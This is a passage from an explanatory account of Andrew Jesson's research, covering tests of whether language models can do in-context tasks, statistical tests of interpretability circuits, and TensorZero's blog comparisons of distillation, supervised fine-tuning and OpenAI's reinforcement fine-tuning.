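The paper distinguishes errors that more examples could fix from errors due to a lack of ability. Its example is a model that has never seen calculus and answers an integration question with "Dua Lipa". The PHR is meant to measure only the fixable errors, so a user who sees a low PHR still needs to know whether the model can do the task at all.

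### Checking whether the model can do the task

*Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024), presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, proposes a test for this. The test builds on posterior predictive checks, a standard way to criticise a Bayesian model by generating artificial data from it and seeing whether real data look out of place among them.

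The usual check requires drawing rules from the model, so the team again used generated examples instead. Their test also needs a set of real examples that are not in the prompt:

1. Extend the prompt with generated examples, as in the PHR algorithm.
2. From the extended prompt, generate an artificial dataset.
3. Compute the average negative log probability per token (a word or part of a word) for the artificial data and for the real examples that were set aside. A high value means that the model finds the data improbable.
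4. Repeat many times. The generative predictive p-value is the share of runs in which the artificial data score at least as high as the real data.
5. If the p-value is below a chosen level α, conclude that the model cannot do the task.

For example, if the artificial data scored at least as high in 1 of 40 runs, the p-value would be 0.025. With α at 0.05, the user would reject the model for this task.

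A cheaper version skips the first step and works from the original prompt. The team tested both versions on three kinds of data:

- **Tables of numbers.** A model trained on random curves had to detect curves of an unfamiliar type. Both versions did better than a trivial rule at every α the team tried, from 0.01 to 0.5.
- **Images.** A model trained on tiny pictures of house numbers completed half-finished images. The test had to flag handwritten digits and photographs of objects as unfamiliar. Its accuracy was above two thirds, the score for always answering "unfamiliar".
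- **Language.** Llama-2-7b could do SST2 and AG News but was close to chance on RTE and Medical QP. The full version told these groups apart with better than 50% accuracy at every α. The cheaper version was less reliable with short prompts and a low α.

The full version missed fewer tasks that the model could not do, while the version that needs less computation raised fewer false alarms. The full version with α at 0.05 was generally the most accurate. On cubic curves, it gave lower p-values when predictions were less accurate, so users could take a low p-value as a sign that they had too few examples.

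The language result is encouraging but rests on only four datasets, two of each kind. Another potential problem is that the score covers the text of the questions as well as the answers. In a task like Medical QP, the label is a tiny part of each example. A low p-value could therefore mean that the questions are written in an unusual style, even if the model can label them correctly. The p-value could also be high because the questions are written in an ordinary style, even if the model gets the labels wrong.

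### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Both methods assume that a language model's predictions behave like a Bayesian average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this assumption in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and concluded that it does not hold.

Their test uses the martingale property, which says that generating more examples should not change a prediction on average, because the generated examples contain no new information about the world. Predictions for the coin that has landed heads once and tails once have this property. The predicted chance of heads is 1/2, and it rises to 3/5 after a generated head or falls to 2/5 after a generated tail. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average is still 1/2. If a model instead gave 0.7 after a head and 0.4 after a tail, the average would rise to 0.55 without any new evidence.

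Falck and his co-authors give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the property does not hold, the prediction for a patient can depend on the order in which the model fills in the other results, although that order is irrelevant.

They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models, including GPT-4, on simple artificial data. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated another 25, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a small diagnosis task written in words.

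This is a serious objection to the PHR, because with drift the extended prompts would no longer represent the rules that the original prompt left plausible. Jesson and colleagues accept that in-context learning is not perfect Bayesian inference, but reply that these tests are stringent and that the approximation is still useful, since the PHR predicts real errors on several tasks.

Their language experiments also generated only five examples per run, which leaves little room for drift to build up. But five examples may not be enough to identify a rule, and Doob's theorem applies to lists of unlimited length. On SST2, at least, generating ten examples instead of five barely changed the fit with the error rate.

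### Newer models and rival methods

Later work has examined this assumption on newer models, with mixed results. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Fine-tuning the model or starting it with a few independently sampled answers greatly reduced the drift. *Position* (2025), which argues for networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction, reports a similar pattern in such networks, with a small drift in the first few steps.

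Falck's team had found the opposite pattern, with more trouble in longer runs, but on different tasks. If early drift also occurs when a model generates new examples, the five generated in Jesson's language experiments would fall in the unstable early part of the run. Kim and colleagues also note that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, an ideal Bayesian predictor quickly identifies the right type of task as it sees more examples. This supports the general view of in-context learning as Bayesian inference, but a particular language model may not meet the assumptions. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites Falck's results as a reason for caution in using language models in place of human research participants.

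In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) avoid long runs of generated examples. They add a single extra question to the prompt and measure how much its possible answers reduce the uncertainty about the original question. They also average over different orders of the examples and discard extra questions that change the prediction too much. The method gives an upper limit on aleatoric uncertainty and a lower limit on epistemic uncertainty.

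They tested the method on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. In one test with Qwen2.5-14B, they used uncertainty estimates to recognise questions from a different dataset than the examples in the prompt. Epistemic uncertainty did better than total uncertainty in four of six pairings, but did worse than random guessing in three of the six. Their method also assumes that the model's behaviour is roughly Bayesian, an assumption they acknowledge fails over long runs.

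*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty using activity inside the model, so it requires access to more than the model's output probabilities. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) aims to predict hallucinations before the model answers, without the repeated sampling that makes the PHR computationally demanding. It trains a small model to predict how much a language model's answers would vary in meaning. It tests these predictions against whether answers to trivia and exam questions were correct, which is closer to the everyday meaning of hallucination than what the PHR measures.

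## Testing circuits at Columbia and fine-tuning at TensorZero, 2024 to 2026

### Columbia: testing claims about circuits

Jesson's hallucination papers used the probabilities of a language model's answers to evaluate it. During the same period at Columbia, he also contributed to a paper on how language models work internally.

Many researchers suspect that a language model performs each task mostly through a circuit, a small subset of its connections. If they are right, they could explain a model's behaviour, and perhaps control it, by studying only those connections. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of this idea and applied them to six published circuits. Claudia Shi was the first of four joint first authors, and Jesson was sixth of the eight authors. They presented the work at the NeurIPS conference.

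The paper treats a language model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. The edges carry the output of one node to another. A circuit is a set of edges that leads from the input to the output.

One of the six circuits is from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the model should continue with a number above 73. Its score is the probability it gives to the years that fit, minus the probability it gives to those that don't.

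To see what a circuit can do alone, researchers have to remove the rest of the network. They can't just delete an edge, because the node at the end of it still needs an input. Ablation replaces that input with a value meant to carry no relevant information. The simplest choice is zero. A more elaborate method, symmetric token replacement, has three steps:

1. Change the key word in the text, for example from 1973 to 1901. The sentence still makes sense, but the model no longer has to pick a year after 1973.
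2. Run the model on the altered text and store the output of every node.
3. Run the model on the original text. Edges in the circuit carry their normal values, and all other edges carry the stored ones.

Researchers can also "knock out" the circuit by replacing the values on its edges and leaving the rest of the network intact.

Shi and colleagues argue that an ideal circuit would do the task as well as the whole model, be needed for the model to do the task, and contain no unnecessary edges. They turned these properties into three strict tests and added two less strict ones.

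| Test | Null hypothesis | Comparison | The circuit passes if the null is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the whole model on 40% to 60% of inputs | Whole model | Retained |
| Independence | With the circuit knocked out, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Whole model | Retained |
| Minimality | Removing an edge matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges | Copies of the circuit with a random path added | Retained for every edge |
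| Sufficiency | The circuit matches the model's scores better than fewer than 90% of random circuits do | Random circuits of a chosen size | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | Knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out at most 90% of random circuits | Random circuits from the whole model, or only from outside the circuit | Rejected |

The minimality test compares each edge in a circuit with irrelevant edges, but nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues therefore added a random path to the circuit, assumed the circuit did not need it, removed one of the new edges and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this at least 1,000 times for each circuit. An edge in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than these removals typically do. Because testing many edges would produce some false alarms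 by chance, they also divided the significance level by the number of edges.

For the two lenient tests, they drew 100 random circuits. At a significance level of 5%, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to pass. The user can make the sufficiency test harder by drawing larger random circuits, which are more likely to contain the whole candidate circuit.

Two of the six circuits were synthetic. Their makers used Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a working network, so they knew exactly which parts did the work. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. The strict tests gave these results:

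| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr-R (synthetic) | Reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr-P (synthetic) | Compute the proportion of x's in a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in a description of some code | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
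| Indirect object | Work out who received the apple in "John gave an apple to" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Pick a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The synthetic circuits satisfy equivalence by design. Their scores are identical to the full model's, so neither outscores the other, and the team could not run the equivalence test on them. Among the discovered circuits, the indirect object circuit came closest to equivalence, outscoring GPT-2 on 24% of inputs. The figure was 10% for docstring, 7% for greater-than and 3% for induction, even though induction did best on the other two tests.

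The paper's main text counts the docstring circuit as minimal, but this conflicts with an appendix, which reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges matter significantly more than irrelevant ones. The induction and docstring circuits, which had the best results among the discovered circuits, come from toy models with two and four layers, so those results may not hold for larger networks.

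The discovered circuits did better on the lenient tests. The greater-than and indirect object circuits matched GPT-2's scores better than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits with 30% of the edges. Knocking out any of the four did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. The docstring circuit no longer passed this test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

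These circuits are therefore far from random, but some include many unnecessary edges. The team could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

When the team used token replacement for ablation, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the greater-than or indirect object circuit. One possible reason is that replacing every value is equivalent to running the model on the altered sentence, which still produces a sensible answer. Replacing only some values mixes signals from two sentences, and the result may be worse than either. The pattern disappeared when the team replaced values with zeros instead. They concluded that damage from a knockout is not enough to show that a circuit is good.

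Replacing a value with zero may give a node an input it never receives in normal use, so a fall in performance could come from the unfamiliar input instead of the missing information. Token replacement gives each node a realistic value, but it removes only the information that differs between the two sentences. In the war example, it can show how the model uses "73" but not how it predicts that a year should come next.

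A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they fail to detect a difference or a relationship, which can happen just because there are too few data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this occurs. The induction circuit passed the independence test on 40 passages of text, which may have been too few to reveal a weak relationship. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that circuits can change with the experimental setup, and that researchers could misuse the tests by trying different settings until a circuit passes.

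Two major laboratories have since put less emphasis on explaining networks in full. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses in safety. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has also moved away from trying to explain a model's mechanisms completely.

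Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he proposes as a working hypothesis that the neurons and circuits of modern networks are mostly understandable as they are. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. If he is right, circuits should be easier to find and describe, but researchers would still need tests like those from Columbia, because a clear description of a circuit can be wrong about how much of the model's behaviour the circuit explains.

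### TensorZero: is fine-tuning worth the money?

In July 2025 Jesson joined TensorZero, which made open-source software for companies building products on language models. The software sent requests to models from different providers, recorded the responses and any feedback, and used those records to evaluate and fine-tune models.

Jesson had already worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high reward. In *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023), which appeared at the ICML conference in 2024, the program has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates the expected reward. An action's advantage is q − v, where q is the expected reward after taking that action and v is the expected reward from the program's usual behaviour in the same situation. If v is 5, an action with a q of 8 has an advantage of 3, and one with a q of 4 has an advantage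 of −1.

Ordinary training would make the first action more likely and the second less likely. The paper's method replaces negative advantages with zero, so only the first action affects what the program learns. (ReLU is the name of the function that does this.) The paper shows that the average positive advantage can be no larger than the average of

r + max(0, γv(s′) − v(s))

Here r is the immediate reward, s and s′ are the current and next situations, and γ is a discount on later rewards. If the value of the situation rarely rises much from one step to the next, the second term is small. The average positive advantage can then be high only if the program's reward is also high.

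Some of Jesson's work for the company was also based on learning from successes and ignoring failures. TensorZero's blog lists three posts by Jesson. The earliest is *From NER to Agents*, written with the company's founders Gabriel Bianconi and Viraj Mehta. It examines whether automated prompt engineering, where software searches for better instructions to give a model, extends from a simple task, picking out names in text, to complex tasks that take an agent many steps.

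In the next post, *Distillation with Programmatic Data Curation*, Jesson, Bianconi and colleagues used distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. They had the large model attempt a set of tasks, kept only the successful attempts, and used them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on examples of the desired output. The filter requires only a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, so nobody has to write example answers by hand. One drawback is that the small model is not trained on the tasks the large model could not do.

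The team collected 446 successful attempts by GPT-4.1 at a navigation game and 671 at a task that involved searching Wikipedia for evidence about a claim. They fine-tuned three small models from OpenAI, two from Google and one open model, Qwen3-8B. On the Wikipedia task, three of the small models succeeded more often than GPT-4.1.

The post measures savings by the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. These are some of the results:

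| Fine-tuned model | Picking out names | Navigation | Wikipedia search | Airline customer service | Retail customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 31.0 times cheaper than GPT-4.1 | 29.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

The post's title gives savings of 5 to 30 times, but five of the 30 results were below that range. The measure also counts only the price of a failed attempt, not any other losses the failure causes. Suppose a large model costs 10 cents a try and succeeds 80% of the time, while a small one costs half a cent and succeeds 40% of the time. Each success costs 12.5 cents with the large model and 1.25 cents with the small one, so the small model is ten times cheaper by this measure, even though it fails 60% of customers.

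The team also reported reliability, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of doing so. Most of the small models also improved on this measure in the navigation game, but Qwen3-8B did not.

On Hacker News, a reader of the post *Fine-tuned small LLMs can beat large ones with programmatic data curation* objected that picking out names was not challenging, since systems already did it well in 2016. Bianconi replied that the team had deliberately chosen tasks of varying difficulty. The savings were indeed smaller on customer service, where a model has to use tools and follow a company's rules over a long conversation.

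Jesson alone wrote the third post, *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* (2025), which compares SFT with RFT, a newer service from OpenAI. In RFT, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model doesn't have to copy an example, it can find a better answer than the one provided. Jesson used a language model as the grader. It compared each answer with one from a successful attempt and scored it from 0 to 1 according to written criteria.

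OpenAI charged $100 for each hour of RFT, plus the cost of the grader. Jesson could therefore afford only very small training sets:

| Task | Training data | RFT cost | SFT cost on the same data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out names | 10 examples | $65.07 | $0.09 | 723 |
| Coding in a terminal | 2 conversations (17 model responses) | $168.57 | $0.70 | 241 |
| Retail customer service | 2 conversations (23 model responses) | $201.85 | $1.80 | 112 |

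The results differed by task:

- On picking out names, RFT improved the model with only ten examples. SFT on all 127 available examples did better still, for $0.41.
- On coding, RFT clearly helped, while SFT made performance worse with both the small training set and the full one.
- On customer service, RFT made performance worse. SFT improved it with two conversations and also with all 332, which cost $29.27.

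Jesson estimated that RFT on the full customer service data would have cost $10,591. The conversations in that data contain 3,866 responses, or 483 training steps in batches of eight. At nearly eight minutes a step, training would have taken about 64 hours and cost $6,373, with the grader making up the rest of the total. OpenAI's content checks would have blocked the job anyway, since they rejected all the full training sets, including the one for picking out names, which contained only ordinary newspaper text.

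Jesson's answer to the question in the title was "not yet" for most uses. The cost difference is too large to depend on fine details of the experiment, but the performance comparison is much less certain. He used RFT on o4-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, and SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, which does not, so some of the difference on coding could come from the models rather than the training methods. Two conversations are also a tiny sample, and he had to try several random selections to find data that OpenAI would accept. The coding test had only 39 tasks, although the models attempted each one five times.

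The grader's instructions may also have caused problems. For both coding and customer service, an answer as good as the reference could earn 1.0 under one criterion and 0.5 under another. This alone cannot explain why customer service got worse, since coding improved under the same wording. Jesson said he could not tell whether the poor result came from RFT or from how he had set it up, because finding out would have cost too much. He suggested that learned value functions, like the critic in his earlier paper, could make reinforcement learning more efficient.

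Both fine-tuning posts also advertised TensorZero's software as a way to do the same work, so the company had an interest in showing that fine-tuning is worthwhile. It had less obvious reason to favour SFT over RFT, because its software supported both. Jesson also released the code for the comparison. OpenAI has since begun winding down its fine-tuning platform, so the prices are now mainly of historical interest.

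On 13 June 2026, TensorZero's chief executive, Bianconi, wrote in a Hacker News discussion titled *AI OSS tool repo goes archived over night after raising $7.3M Seed* that the company had decided earlier that week to wind down the project. He called the title misleading. He said the company had raised the $7.3 million in 2024, had spent about $3 million, mostly on salaries for a small team, and was returning the rest to investors. The code would stay online under an open-source licence, but the team would no longer maintain it.

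Asked for the main lesson, Bianconi wrote that an open-source company has to find a market first for its free software and then again for a paid product. He added that AI changes so quickly that a company can easily make a mistake and fall behind. In his announcement, he did not say what Jesson or the other staff would do next.
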